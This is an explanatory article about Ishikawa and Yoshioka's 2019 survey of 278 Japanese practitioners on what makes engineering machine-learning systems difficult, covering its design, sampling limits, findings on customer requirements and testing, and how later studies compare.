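# Fuyuki Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka's 2019 survey of engineers' difficulties with machine-learning systems

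## Why was the survey made, and who answered it?

In June and July 2018, a Japanese research group ran a web survey of people who had worked on machine-learning (ML) systems, meaning software in which at least one part gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules written by a programmer. The group wanted to learn which parts of the work these practitioners found hard, and why. It received 278 valid answers. Fuyuki Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka, two software engineering researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), analysed them in *How Do Engineers Perceive Difficulties in Engineering of Machine-Learning Systems?* (2019), a paper for the CESSER-IP workshop at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in May 2019.

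Ishikawa and Yoshioka wanted the answers to guide research. In the abstract, they argue that frameworks and libraries already gave developers strong support in implementing ML systems, but that work on engineering methods was still at an early stage and the pressing task was to identify the challenges researchers should take up. Asking practitioners is a sensible way to start, but it yields perceptions. A person may call a task hard because it is hard or because nobody has yet taught them how to do it.

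### Writing rules and learning from data

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funder of research, called in December 2018 for a new branch of software engineering to deal with ML. JST's *AI応用システムの安全性・信頼性を確保する新世代ソフトウェア工学の確立* (2018) gives the example of a program that detects faults in a machine. In conventional development, an engineer writes the condition for reporting a fault, such as a temperature sensor reading above 90°C. In ML development, people instead supply examples of normal and abnormal cases, and a training algorithm works out a condition that separates them.

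The conventional rule is easy to agree on, build and check. The customer and supplier settle on 90°C, a programmer writes one line of code, and a tester checks the output for 89 and 91. Larger projects follow the same order, which engineers often draw as a V. The left side goes down from requirements (statements of what the system must do, or how well) to design and then code, and the right side goes up from tests of single units to tests of combined units and then of the whole system. Engineers who use this scheme assume that they can split a system's functions into smaller and smaller pieces and then build up confidence in the whole from confidence in the pieces.

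That assumption doesn't hold when a system learns from training data. JST describes a property that engineers call CACE, "changing anything changes everything", in which adding one training example can change the behaviour of the entire trained part. In deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, the learned condition consists of numerical weights that people cannot read as they would a written rule, so a tester who finds a wrong output has no line of code to correct. There is also no obvious list of cases to test. For a self-driving car, JST mentions rain, fog, a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle and a head emerging from a manhole, and asks how many such cases would be enough.

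With machine learning, even a good test result is weaker evidence of how a system will perform in use than it used to be. Ishikawa and Tokumoto (2019), in *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証* ("Testing and verification of machine-learning systems"), explain that an accuracy figure applies only to the data set used to measure it, and that the system may meet very different data in use. A supplier cannot promise a level of accuracy beforehand, and the customer may not know what level would satisfy them, since 100% is out of reach.

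ML adds to an uncertainty that software developers already knew. Ishikawa and Tokumoto concede that conventional projects, too, increasingly had trouble estimating in advance how hard a system would be to build and whether it would please its users, and that many teams had therefore moved to short cycles of building and feedback. JST saw a lack of methods for assuring the quality of trained parts, but warns that this does not make the parts inherently worse. It adds that the short code of a learning algorithm even leaves less room for bugs. The questionnaire could also show whether practitioners saw ML as different in degree from earlier software or as a break with the past.

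### Contracts, trials and a new research group

Ishikawa described the commercial side of the problem to the journalist Keiichi Murayama in *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, the September 2018 issue of the institute's magazine, NII Today. A company that wrote software to calculate taxes or keep employee records could discuss with the client what the system was worth and work out the cost from there. With ML, Ishikawa said, nobody can determine how accurate the system will be until it is built. The company and the client therefore have to decide whether to sign a contract before they know the system's accuracy, which is the main thing the client is paying for.

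Companies often responded by building a proof of concept, or trial version, before committing to the full project. Ishikawa thought this helped less than it seemed to. Some teams put too much effort into the trial. A system that does well on trial data also may not do well on the data it receives later, and the client may then complain that it is not accurate enough. He said some of the engineers' worries begin after the proof of concept has succeeded. He wanted better tools for talking to clients, and clients who understood that some errors would always remain.

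Ishikawa was not pessimistic about the technology. He was most impressed that ML systems can do vaguely defined things that people cannot put into words, whereas older methods required people to state what they wanted as rules. But this attraction is also a source of trouble, because a wish that nobody can put into words is hard to write into a contract. In the interview, which was published after the questionnaire had closed, Ishikawa gave his impressions from engineers he met regularly but no counts.

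Ishikawa's background was in optimisation and formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to show that software has a given property. He took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2007. When the survey ran, he and Yoshioka were both associate professors in the same division of NII. Yoshioka led a JST-funded project on reliable ML systems from November 2018 to March 2020. *高信頼な機械学習応用システムによる価値創造* ("Creating value with highly reliable machine-learning systems"), Yoshioka's final report on the project, lists requirements, design, testing and verification as NII's share of the work. Some index pages give the wrong affiliations for the pair. The Synapse entry for Ishikawa and Yoshioka, for example, assigns Ishikawa to Waseda University and adds Toshiba to Yoshioka's affiliation, but NII's own documents from 2018 and 2019 place both at NII.

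Ishikawa and Yoshioka had already taken a position before they ran the survey. In January 2018 they announced a workshop session with Imai and Hiroshi Maruyama of the company Preferred Networks (Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues, 2018). The announcement claimed that conventional software engineering was of almost no use for ML and that developers were relying on trial and error. It called for a new discipline, which Maruyama had named *kikai gakushū kōgaku*, machine learning engineering. In April the Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE) began as a special interest group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology. According to JST, more than 500 people came to its opening symposium in May. *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018), in the Japanese edition of the magazine NII Today, lists Ishikawa as the group's chair.

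MLSE's leading members saw a precedent in the software crisis of about half a century earlier, when projects overran their budgets and deadlines and much of the software produced was poor (Nogayama and Maruyama 2019, *編集にあたって*, "From the editors"). Software engineering grew out of the effort to deal with that crisis. These members expected ML developers to get through their own crisis in the same way, and they described MLSE as a place to exchange methods and organize the knowledge. A group with that purpose needs to know early where its members are stuck, and the questionnaire went out the month after the symposium.

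### The questionnaire and the people who answered

*高信頼な機械学習応用システム* ("Highly reliable machine-learning systems"), a 2019 poster from the institute by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues, describes the survey's design. Respondents filled in a web form, which the organisers advertised in the MLSE community, in software engineering research groups, through the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, on mailing lists for data scientists and on social media.

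The questionnaire covered eight parts of the work: making decisions with customers, collecting and managing training data, designing the architecture, testing and assuring quality, operating the system, finding and fixing problems, updating the system and managing the project. Respondents rated each part on a scale from "the usual methods will do" to "we need a fundamentally different way of thinking", or answered that they did not know. Another question was which quality attributes, the properties by which people judge a system, such as safety or privacy, had mattered in past projects and which would matter in future ones.

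The poster breaks the 278 respondents down by industry and by job:

| Industry | Share | Job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 31% | Research and development | 34% |
| Software | 23% | Software development | 26% |
| Information services | 23% | Information systems (IT department) | 7% |
| Education | 6% | Product planning | 4% |
| Internet and web services | 6% | Product development | 4% |
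| Finance and insurance | 3% | System operation and management | 3% |
| Other services | 3% | Personnel, training and education | 3% |
| Public bodies | 2% | Quality management or assurance | 2% |
| Wholesale and retail | 2% | Corporate planning | 2% |
| Mass media | 1% | Manufacturing and production | 2% |
| | | General management | 1% |
| | | Other | 12% |

Manufacturers gave about 86 of the answers, more than any other industry, which fits with Japanese car and electronics makers trying out ML at the time. Software firms, information services and web companies together gave just over half. This spread across industries is a strength of the survey. In 2018, a study of only large internet companies would have been easier to arrange, but it would have missed the firms that build ML into physical products or deliver it to clients under contract.

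Three in five respondents worked in research and development or in software development. About eight people worked in system operation. Only 2% worked in quality management or assurance, which involves showing by tests and other evidence that a system is good enough to release. The poster rounds its percentages, so that 2% is five or six people. Job titles are a rough guide, since developers in many firms also test what they build and may look after it for years. But most of what the survey reports about testing and operation comes from people whose main job was something else, and specialists in quality assurance might have judged the same difficulties differently.

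### How far the sample can carry a percentage

If the organisers had drawn their 278 people at random from all practitioners, statistics would give a simple answer. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a result of 50%, this comes to 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 278) = 1.96 × 0.030 = 0.059, or about 6 percentage points either way. A reported 50% would then be compatible with anything from 44% to 56% among practitioners in general. The margin would be wider for subgroups, at nearly 11 points for the 86 or so respondents from manufacturing. The six in quality assurance are too few for the calculation to be useful.

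The formula accounts only for chance variation in random samples, but these respondents chose to answer an open invitation. Suppose that exactly half of all practitioners think testing needs a fundamentally new approach, and that these people are twice as likely as the rest to fill in a form about difficulties. Two thirds of the answers, or 67%, would then favour a new approach, an error of 17 points and almost three times the calculated margin. With 2,780 respondents, the margin would shrink to about 2 points, but the result would still be 67%. These response habits are invented, and the real ones could have had the opposite effect, for instance if the people with the worst problems had no time for questionnaires.

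The poster gives no response rate, which would have given some idea of how large such effects could be. The invitation was spread over mailing lists and social media, so there was no way to count the people who saw it and didn't respond. A random sample was hardly an option either, because it requires a list of the population to draw from. *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (2024), a survey of the same field six years later, explains that its researchers could not construct a random sample because there was still no general understanding of what the population of ML professionals looks like. MLSE's open call was a reasonable choice in 2018, but a percentage from the survey describes these 278 people, and extending it to Japanese practitioners at large requires further evidence.

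Ishikawa and Yoshioka limit their claim in the abstract to difficulties and causes "as perceived by practitioners". In the poster, they add no caveats and do not explain what made an answer valid.

The first invitations are a likely source of bias, because they went to the MLSE circle. People who join a group founded on the view that the old methods fail on ML are more likely than others to hold that view, and several hundred of them had attended a symposium on the subject a few weeks before. The organisers also published their own opinion while the form was open. In *機械学習システムへのソフトウェア工学の進化* ("The evolution of software engineering towards machine-learning systems"), a poster that announced the questionnaire as under way, Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2018) wrote that established approaches fail on many points and listed examples. The strongest answer on the form, that earlier ways of thinking hardly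 work any more, used much the same words. Respondents could choose a milder answer, and the calls sent through the artificial intelligence society and the data scientists' lists will also have reached people with no stake in the new discipline. But the poster does not report which channel each respondent came through, and the form may not have recorded it, so nobody can check whether the MLSE circle answered differently from everyone else.

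## What did the engineers find difficult, and why?

For each of the eight activities on the form, respondents picked one of five answers. Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues print the wording, which in English runs roughly as follows:

- The usual methods, frameworks and tools will do.
- Specialised methods, frameworks and tools are already usable to some extent.
- The existing ideas carry over, but the methods, frameworks and tools are immature, which is probably a matter of time.
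- Earlier ways of thinking hardly work any more, and the activity needs a fundamentally different one.
- Unclear, or don't know.

This scale measures how far old methods fail, not how much effort the work takes. An engineer could truthfully answer that the usual methods are enough for labelling photographs by hand, even if the job took three months, and still call for a new way of thinking about a task that takes an afternoon.

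The difference between the third and fourth answers matters most for research policy, since immature tools need investment and time, whereas failed ideas have to be replaced. But respondents who thought that about half of the old ideas survive had no answer between the two and had to choose one. A note in the fourth answer also makes it milder than it sounds, because the "new" way of thinking could be one that somebody had proposed but that had never become mainstream. A respondent could therefore choose the strongest answer and still believe that the solution was already in the research literature.

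### The eight activities

According to Felderer, Lavesson and Gorschek (2024), who later surveyed ML practitioners internationally, two activities stood out in the answers: making decisions with customers, and testing and quality assurance. Ishikawa and Tokumoto report that 40% of respondents said testing and quality assurance needs a fundamentally different way of thinking, which is about 111 people if all 278 rated it. That is a lot of people for such a drastic answer, but the other 60% chose a milder one or didn't know, even though the organisers had sent their first invitations to a group that was likely to favour the drastic one.

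Within about six months of the survey, Ishikawa and Tokumoto offered explanations for why old methods would fail in these activities, as did JST. These explanations are expert analysis and do not come from the respondents.

Suppliers and customers keep making decisions during the project because nobody can promise an accuracy figure at the start. Some of these decisions concern which errors the customer can tolerate. For instance, a customer may accept low precision as long as recall is high. Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. If 10 of 1,000 machine parts are faulty and a detector flags 40 parts, including 9 of the faulty ones, its recall is 9/10, or 90%, and its precision is 9/40, or 22.5%. A factory with an inspector to recheck the 40 parts may be happy with that, but one that scraps every flagged part will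 throw away 31 good ones. The supplier can't choose between these outcomes without knowing the customer's costs. Motohashi, Mikami and Morimoto, in *A survey of the method of requirement definition for systems using machine learning*, add other matters that ordinary requirements methods leave out, such as how accuracy translates into economic value and how the supplier will update the model.

Training data partly replaces program code, but established quality control deals with code and design documents, so teams have few methods for specifying or auditing a data set. Ishikawa and Tokumoto found engineers divided even on whether to keep test data separate. Some wanted to use every available example for training. Others wanted an independent inspector to prepare the test data, and perhaps to use it only once, because a team that can retry without limit will tune its model until it passes.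 Nobody had evidence on which practice worked better.

The old ideas may carry over better to architecture design. If one component is bound to make errors, designers can arrange the rest of the system so that the errors do little harm. JST describes designs in which conventional methods fix a range of safe actions and the ML component chooses only within it. Safety engineers have long worked with unreliable parts, and designers can build on their methods. Designers can also work out which errors matter. For example, a driving system that fails to recognise a vehicle far ahead will not crash into it for that reason alone.

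Operating and updating a model is difficult because it can get worse without anyone changing it. Customers change their habits, new objects appear on the road, and new cameras produce slightly different images. Ishikawa and Tokumoto therefore advise operators to monitor the model's inputs as well as its accuracy. A team can also let the model keep learning from live data, but then bad data will change it too. JST gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up discriminatory remarks and conspiracy theories from malicious users in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

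Debugging is difficult first because it is hard to define a bug. An ordinary program has a bug if its output differs from the expected one, but an ML team has to tolerate some wrong outputs, so someone must decide which ones need fixing. Finding the cause is then difficult, and the team usually has to retrain the model with examples that may fix one fault and introduce another.

Project managers need a budget and a staffing plan, even if nobody can know the outcome without trying. JST judges effort to be far harder to estimate than in conventional projects. Ishikawa and Tokumoto also point out that a team that sets no acceptance criteria before it sees the results may talk itself into accepting them.

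The results don't show that old methods work well in the six activities that stood out less. Few respondents worked mainly in system operation, and those who had built nothing beyond trial versions had little experience of running or updating a system. Some of them may have chosen a middling answer, or "don't know", because they lacked experience.

### The causes that respondents chose

Respondents were also asked what made the work difficult. They chose causes from a prepared list and wrote 127 answers in their own words. According to Felderer and colleagues, they most often chose imperfection, the lack of an oracle and uncertain behaviour.

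All three correspond to properties of ML that Ishikawa and Yoshioka had listed on a poster while the form was still open. The answers are good evidence that practitioners recognised the researchers' explanations in their own work, but weaker evidence about causes the researchers hadn't thought of. Finding those would require looking at the open-text answers.

Imperfection means that a trained model will always get some cases wrong, which makes it hard for engineers and customers to agree on requirements. Published research gives customers limited help because most studies test whether a new method beats an older one, not whether either is good enough to buy.

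A model's imperfection also makes its test results less informative. When an ordinary program fails a test, its programmer knows something is broken. But if a team expects its model to be wrong one time in ten, it learns almost nothing from a single wrong output. A worse problem is that a mistake in the training data or the learning program may go unnoticed because the model's accuracy still looks respectable. Programmers rely on unit tests to catch an error soon after it enters a component, when they know roughly where to look, but Ishikawa and Tokumoto argue that this isn't possible with a trained model.

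In software testing, an oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine the correct output for a given input. A robot that has learnt by trial and error often has several reasonable moves, so there is no single correct output. Images from a self-driving car do have correct answers, but someone has to mark every pedestrian. Automatic marking is cheaper but makes mistakes. Mass testing is much less useful without an oracle. A tester can run an ordinary program on millions of random inputs and learn something from each crash, but a neural network rarely crashes. It returns an answer, which the tester can't check without an oracle.

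Metamorphic testing partly gets around this problem. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. Ishikawa and Tokumoto give the example of a shop that uses its purchase records to rank products to recommend. Nobody can say whether the ranking is correct, but if the tester deletes the top product from the records and runs the system again, the second and third products should move up to first and second. If they don't, something is wrong. The tester can repeat this check on any valid set of records. This technique fits the note in the strongest answer on the survey form, because it differs from ordinary pass-or-fail testing but was available in 2018.

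Uncertain behaviour means that people cannot work out by reasoning how a model will handle an input they haven't tried. Such reasoning saves testers of ordinary software a lot of work. Under the 90°C rule for detecting faults, readings of 95 and 120 degrees follow the same path in the code, so one test covers both. Ishikawa and Yoshioka point out that a trained model may give different outputs for two very similar inputs. JST describes an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a stop sign with noise too slight to matter to a person, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign.

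Engineers can't easily tell when they have tested enough. A common measure for ordinary code is the share of its branches that the tests have run. With a neural network, a team can reach 100% with little effort and learn almost nothing. Researchers had proposed measuring the share of artificial neurons that the test data activates, so a test set that activates 4 of 9 neurons would score 44%. Ishikawa and Tokumoto report that experts had not agreed on whether a high score means the testing is sufficient. For quality assurance, a supplier therefore has statistics on the cases it has tested but no general argument about how the system will behave in others.

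Another property listed in the 2018 poster is that it is hard to explain why a model produced a particular output. This is a problem when the customer asks for a reason. Strictly speaking, the reason is that the training data and the learning method suggested the output, but that will not satisfy a bank employee who has to refuse someone a loan.

### Higher accuracy, more weak spots

Overall accuracy figures can also mislead. Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues give the example of an image-recognition model whose accuracy rises from 78% to 82% after its developers expand the training data. The new model is better by the usual standard, but measuring accuracy for particular kinds of input, such as red cars, shows that it does badly in different areas than before, and in more of them.

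Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a team tests both versions on the same 1,000 images:

| Kind of image | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 600 | 492 (82%) | 546 (91%) |
| Night | 200 | 120 (60%) | 164 (82%) |
| Fog | 100 | 84 (84%) | 55 (55%) |
| Snow | 100 | 84 (84%) | 55 (55%) |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 820 (82%) |

The new model gets 98 more images right by day and at night, but 58 fewer in fog and snow, for a net gain of 40. The old model had one weak area, night, and the new one has two. Overall accuracy depends mostly on clear days because they make up most of the test set. A customer whose vehicles work in a snowy region should prefer the old model, even though its overall accuracy is lower.

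The poster's remedy is to compare the model's performance in each area with the requirements and retrain where it falls short. The team must therefore know which areas matter to the customer before judging the model, and must label its test images by weather, time of day and so on. Testing and making decisions with customers, the two activities that stood out in the survey, are hard to separate here. A tester with only an overall target of 80% would have to reject the old model and accept the new one.

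### Which qualities mattered, and which would matter later

Respondents could name several quality attributes as important in past projects, and several for future ones. The shares come from Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues:

| Quality attribute | Past projects | Future projects | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing, explainable output | 71.0% | 64.7% | −6.3 |
| Coping with varied inputs | 37.6% | 39.0% | +1.4 |
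| Appeal, interest and variety of output | 29.0% | 32.0% | +3.0 |
| Long-term maintenance and changing conditions | 27.3% | 43.9% | +16.6 |
| Safety | 16.3% | 26.4% | +10.1 |
| Security | 11.4% | 23.0% | +11.6 |
| Privacy | 10.2% | 17.5% | +7.3 |

Explainability, the degree to which people can be given a reason they understand and accept for an output, ranked first by a wide margin in both columns, but unexplained outputs were not among the three causes that respondents chose most often. These results are compatible because a team can find that customers care a great deal about reasons and still think that imperfection disrupts its methods more than unexplained outputs do.

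A smaller share of respondents named explainability for future projects than for past ones, but the percentages suggest this was because more people answered the question about future projects. The percentages cannot be shares of all 278 respondents, because 37.6% of 278 is 104.5 people. They do fit whole numbers of people if 245 answered the question about past projects and 269 the question about future ones. This is plausible, since some respondents may have had no suitable past project. If so, 174 people named explainability in answer to each question.

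The other attributes all rose, partly because people named more of them. They named an average of 2.0 attributes each for past projects and 2.5 for future ones, since the seven shares add up to about 203% and 247%. It is easy to call something important in a project that doesn't exist yet, but that can't explain the whole change. If every attribute had grown by the same fifth or so, maintenance would have reached about 33%. Instead it reached 43.9%, moving from fourth place to second, and security doubled.

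One plausible explanation is that many respondents had so far built trial versions or small services and expected to run larger systems for long periods, when models can become outdated and attackers have something to gain. The questionnaire did not test this explanation. It also gave no date for "future," so respondents may have been thinking of next month or the next decade. The answers show what respondents expected in the summer of 2018, but not whether those expectations came true or whether earlier projects were right to give safety and security so little weight. A team may leave security off its list because the system doesn't need it or because nobody has attacked the system yet.

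### Four companies, and a research programme

Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues report on interviews held in February 2019 with two vendors that developed ML systems and two companies that commissioned and used such systems.

These companies needed general criteria for judging data and models. Without them, each worked out for itself how to collect good data and how to tell whether a model or learning algorithm was correct. They also struggled to trace the cause when a model gave a wrong answer. Both difficulties are consistent with the questionnaire results.

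Their trouble with handovers was a newer point. In ordinary development, a team leaves design documents and test data in an agreed form for whoever later runs or improves the system. For ML systems, there was too little guidance on which data, models and know-how to keep, and in what format. This helps explain the concern about long-term maintenance, because a company may be unable to maintain a model after the people who trained it leave and take their knowledge with them. Four companies are too few to show how common the problem was, and the poster does not separate the vendors' complaints from the users'.

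The same poster sets out a research programme whose topics match the difficulties quite closely. But it does not derive the programme from the answers, and the group had already published on two of the topics in 2018, so the survey probably supported plans that were under way.

For requirements, the group proposed ways to record risks and unknowns, such as how accurately a model will recognise something. It also suggested starting with a service that is easy to learn and carries little risk, then extending it gradually from a factory to private grounds and then to public roads. For design, it worked on dependability arguments, which are structured cases for trusting a system. An ordinary argument might split the claim "the system recognises images reliably" into claims about fog, darkness and other conditions. With ML, that split may be incomplete, so the group wanted to state this risk,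 monitor the running system and revise the argument as new evidence came in. Its security topics included detecting malicious changes to training or sensor data, and combining models with ordinary programs so that a failure leaves the system in a safe state.

The group's testing work was a response to the problem of hidden weak spots. The group was developing descriptions of the attributes of test data, for example that a picture shows a cloudy sunrise or that a set contains 2,000 misty images. It planned to combine these with methods for analysing neural networks, so that testers could focus on the inputs that matter to the customer and the features the network responds to.

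Ishikawa and Tokumoto acknowledged that such methods still needed much more work. Researchers had tried most of them only on image classification, usually with a single model, whereas companies often combined several models with hand-written rules. The methods had hardly been used in industry. Testers of ordinary software can often tell from experience when further tests will no longer find enough defects to justify their cost, but almost nobody had built up that experience with ML.

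## How has later research used the survey, and does it agree?

In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), Nahar, Zhang and colleagues pool findings from practitioners in 50 earlier papers and sort 520 excerpts under 24 challenges. They cite Ishikawa and Yoshioka as evidence for four of these: people expect too much of ML, trained models are hard to test and debug, teams work without a defined process, and nobody can estimate the effort in advance. They also cite the survey for the observation that customers don't want to pay for improving a model once it has been delivered. Their related-work section lists it as one of four examples of large practitioner surveys, without describing its results.

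*A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (Giray, 2021) reviews 141 papers from software engineering journals and conferences. Giray cites the survey, usually together with other papers, for the claims that customers ask for perfect systems, that requirements are more uncertain than in ordinary projects, and that users may want a failure explained. The survey is his only source for the advice to tell customers how an imperfect system can still benefit them and to refine requirements through experiments. He also cites it for the point that code coverage provides little information about a trained model, which is a fact about how such models work and doesn't depend on what the 278 respondents thought. Giray writes that researchers had found many of the challenges by asking people and should now study them through experiments and case studies, preferably in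 companies. This criticism applies to the survey too.

Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) give the fullest description of the survey in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*. They note that the questionnaire offered mainly predefined categories and gave an overall trend, without a deep qualitative study of each item. They attribute this observation to Ishikawa and Yoshioka, who chose the design deliberately. The 2024 team includes Giray, as well as Felderer, Lavesson and Gorschek, whose summary of the survey's main results appears in the previous section.

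Kalinowski and colleagues' own survey addresses part of the criticism. Respondents could describe, in their own words, up to three problems for each of seven phases of the work, from understanding the problem to monitoring the finished model. They wrote 1,390 answers. One researcher sorted these into categories, a second reviewed the result, and two more in other countries checked it independently. Open questions can reveal problems that the organisers had not thought to list. But nobody could ask the respondents what they meant, and the number of answers fell from 249 on understanding the problem to 112 on monitoring. Kalinowski and colleagues also never asked whether established methods still work, so their data can't show why so many people in 2018 wanted a fundamentally new approach to testing.

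### What each study measured

| Study | Participants | What the numbers count |
|---|---|---|
| Ishikawa and Yoshioka | 278 people in Japan, 2018 | People who think old methods fail for an activity |
| Wan and colleagues | 14 interviewees, then 342 survey respondents in 26 countries | Differences in agreement between ML and other practitioners |
| Nahar and colleagues | 50 papers covering more than 4,758 practitioners | Papers that report a challenge |
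| Kalinowski and colleagues | 188 people in 25 countries, January to April 2022 | People who choose an answer, and problems they describe |

*How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, a 2019 study by Wan, Xia and colleagues, has the only design that can show whether a difficulty is greater in ML than in other software. The researchers interviewed 14 people at three companies in Hangzhou who had done both kinds of work, and listed 80 possible differences. Focus groups with nine other professionals helped them cut the list to 31 statements. Each of the 342 survey respondents then rated the statements for the software they mainly worked on, and the researchers compared the 98 who worked on ML with the 244 who worked on other software.

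Wan and colleagues measure the gap between ML practitioners and other practitioners with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to +1. For a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, delta is the chance that the ML practitioner agrees more strongly with a statement, minus the chance that the ML practitioner agrees less strongly. The groups differed significantly on 13 of the 31 statements, and on two of those the difference was the opposite of what the interviewees had claimed. The largest gap, 0.45, was on the need for mathematics and statistics. Wan and colleagues class even that as medium, and warn that announcing their survey's purpose may have led people to exaggerate.

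The synthesis by Nahar and colleagues is not independent of the Japanese survey, which is one of its 50 papers and supplies about 7% of its 3,811 survey responses. Some practitioners may also have taken part in more than one of the studies, and seven papers did not report their number of participants.

### Customers and requirements

Later research agrees with the survey most strongly on requirements. In Kalinowski and colleagues' survey, 66.8% of respondents chose managing customer expectations as one of the most difficult requirements activities, and 57.3% chose aligning requirements with data. Respondents also rated understanding the problem as the most complex of the seven phases, and most often named difficulties with it as the main reason projects fail. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reported the requirements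 results a year earlier from the same 188 responses, so the two papers count as one survey.

The 66.8% is less exact than it looks. Kalinowski and colleagues print a 95% interval of 66.6% to 67.0%, but about 170 people answered the neighbouring questions on requirements, and for a random sample of that size the usual formula gives

1.96 × √(0.668 × 0.332 / 170) = 0.071

or 7 points either way. The researchers had a computer draw 1,000 new samples from the answers and averaged the results. Dividing 0.071 by √1,000 gives 0.2 points, which matches the interval they print. It seems to show how precisely the computer found that average, and not how much another group of practitioners might differ. The finding survives a margin of 7 points, but the decimals mean nothing.

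In the synthesis, 17 of the 50 papers report unrealistic expectations. Without the Japanese survey, the count is 16 of 49, so the result doesn't depend on that survey. Practitioners complained of customers who wanted no false alarms, or more accuracy than the available data could support. They usually blamed the customers' lack of knowledge about AI, and they said the same of managers and designers in their own companies. These complaints give only the practitioners' view. Nahar and colleagues excluded studies that had questioned only non-technical people, and a customer might answer that the supplier promised too much.

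Wan and colleagues' interviewees said that requirements were more uncertain in ML, but their own survey found no significant difference (delta 0.10). With only 98 ML practitioners, it could have missed a small one. Giray cites Wan and colleagues among his sources for much greater uncertainty, though only their interviews support that claim. Wan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a requirement can be definite, such as 95% accuracy, while the model's ability to meet it is in doubt. The difficulty would then lie in what the supplier can promise rather than in what the customer wants. This fits the Japanese results, where making decisions with customers was the activity that stood out.

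Wan and colleagues' interviewees said that communicating with customers was harder in ML, but their survey asked how often the work required it. ML practitioners reported less frequent contact (−0.29), which doesn't help much in judging difficulty. People may rarely talk to customers because it is easy, because it is hard or because they have none. Of the 98, 39 built ML frameworks, tools or libraries, and many of them may never have negotiated a contract.

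Some of the difficulty may come from a lack of guidance. Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes (2022), in *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, listed 45 matters to settle when specifying such a system, including how often the customer expects it to be wrong and who is responsible for unexpected results. Eight experienced professionals who were shown the list had not been explicitly aware of many of the items but recognised that they mattered. A checklist can ensure that someone raises the question of accuracy before the contract is signed, though it can't predict what accuracy a model will reach.

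### Testing and quality assurance

Nahar and colleagues found difficulty in testing and debugging models in 19 of the 50 papers they reviewed. Only poor tools and infrastructure for developing models came up as often. Practitioners struggled to say how many and what kinds of mistakes a model may make. They found test data expensive to collect and label, and they worried about models that give wrong answers without crashing. These problems resemble the imperfection and the lack of a test oracle that Ishikawa and Yoshioka's respondents chose most often in 2018.

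The share of papers that report the difficulty, 38%, is close to the 40% of Japanese respondents who said that testing and quality assurance needed a fundamentally different way of thinking, but this is a coincidence. A paper counts whether one interviewee mentioned the difficulty or three hundred people did, and many of the 50 papers were about something else, such as fairness or software architecture.

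Two results from Wan and colleagues support the survey more directly. ML practitioners were more likely than others to say that collecting test data takes a lot of labour (0.27), and less likely to say that good test results guarantee good performance in use (−0.23). But the practitioners didn't find test results significantly harder to reproduce, and they reported more use of automated testing tools, although the interviewees had predicted less. The mix of respondents probably explains the greater use of tools. People who built ML frameworks and libraries used them far more than people who built applications (0.48), and a library consists largely of ordinary code that standard tests can check.

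The support from Kalinowski and colleagues is weaker. Their respondents considered model evaluation important, but it was not among the four phases they rated most complex, which were understanding the problem, collecting data, preparing data and deployment. The apparent disagreement with the Japanese survey may arise because model evaluation is narrower than quality assurance. Kalinowski and colleagues define evaluation as measuring a trained model on data it has not seen, which often means running a script and reading off a score. Quality assurance also includes the harder task of deciding whether the score justifies releasing the whole system. The written answers seem to concern this harder task, since respondents mentioned choosing suitable measures, interpreting the results and building a reliable test set.

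Researchers have studied testing and quality, one of the survey's two main difficulties, far more than requirements. Giray counted 69 experiments on testing and quality and two on requirements. Testing is easier to experiment on because researchers can try out a method on public images, whereas experiments on requirements need customers to take part. Even for testing, Giray found only prototype tools and proposals with weak experimental support. Of the 93 experiments and case studies he examined, 57 used image classification, so it is unclear how well the methods would work for a bank or a factory that uses other kinds of data.

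### Data

Data ranks higher in the later studies than in the Japanese survey, where collecting and managing training data was not one of the two activities that stood out. In the survey by Kalinowski and colleagues, collecting and preparing data came second and third for complexity and took up about 34% of all effort. Poor data quality was also among the most common reasons given for failed projects. Nahar and colleagues found difficulties with data quality in 17 papers, the same number that reported unrealistic expectations. ML practitioners in the survey by Wan and colleagues were more likely than others to say that processing data was important to success (0.26) and that the available data limited what their software could do (0.22).

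The results can all be true, because Ishikawa and Yoshioka's Japanese questionnaire was about whether established methods still work, not how much work was involved. Practitioners may also have become more aware of data problems between 2018 and 2022, but no researchers asked them the same question in both years.

The two surveys' figures on quality attributes also aren't directly comparable. In the 2018 Japanese survey, 71.0% of those who answered named explainability as important in past projects. In 2022, 37.7% named it as a requirement that typically played a major role. The 2022 form offered data quality as an option, which 69.8% chose, but data quality isn't among the seven attributes in the published Japanese results. The Japanese explainability item was also broader, because it covered output that people find convincing as well as output that someone can explain.

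### Operation and maintenance

According to Kalinowski and colleagues, respondents reported that 45% of their projects had gone into production and that only 39% of the models in production were monitored. About 71% worked in organisations without MLOps practices such as automatic retraining and redeployment. Those who wrote about monitoring often said that they lacked experience and had to build their own tools. These answers make it more plausible that the Japanese respondents, four years earlier, rated operation without having done much of it, but they don't prove it, because they came from different people in other countries.

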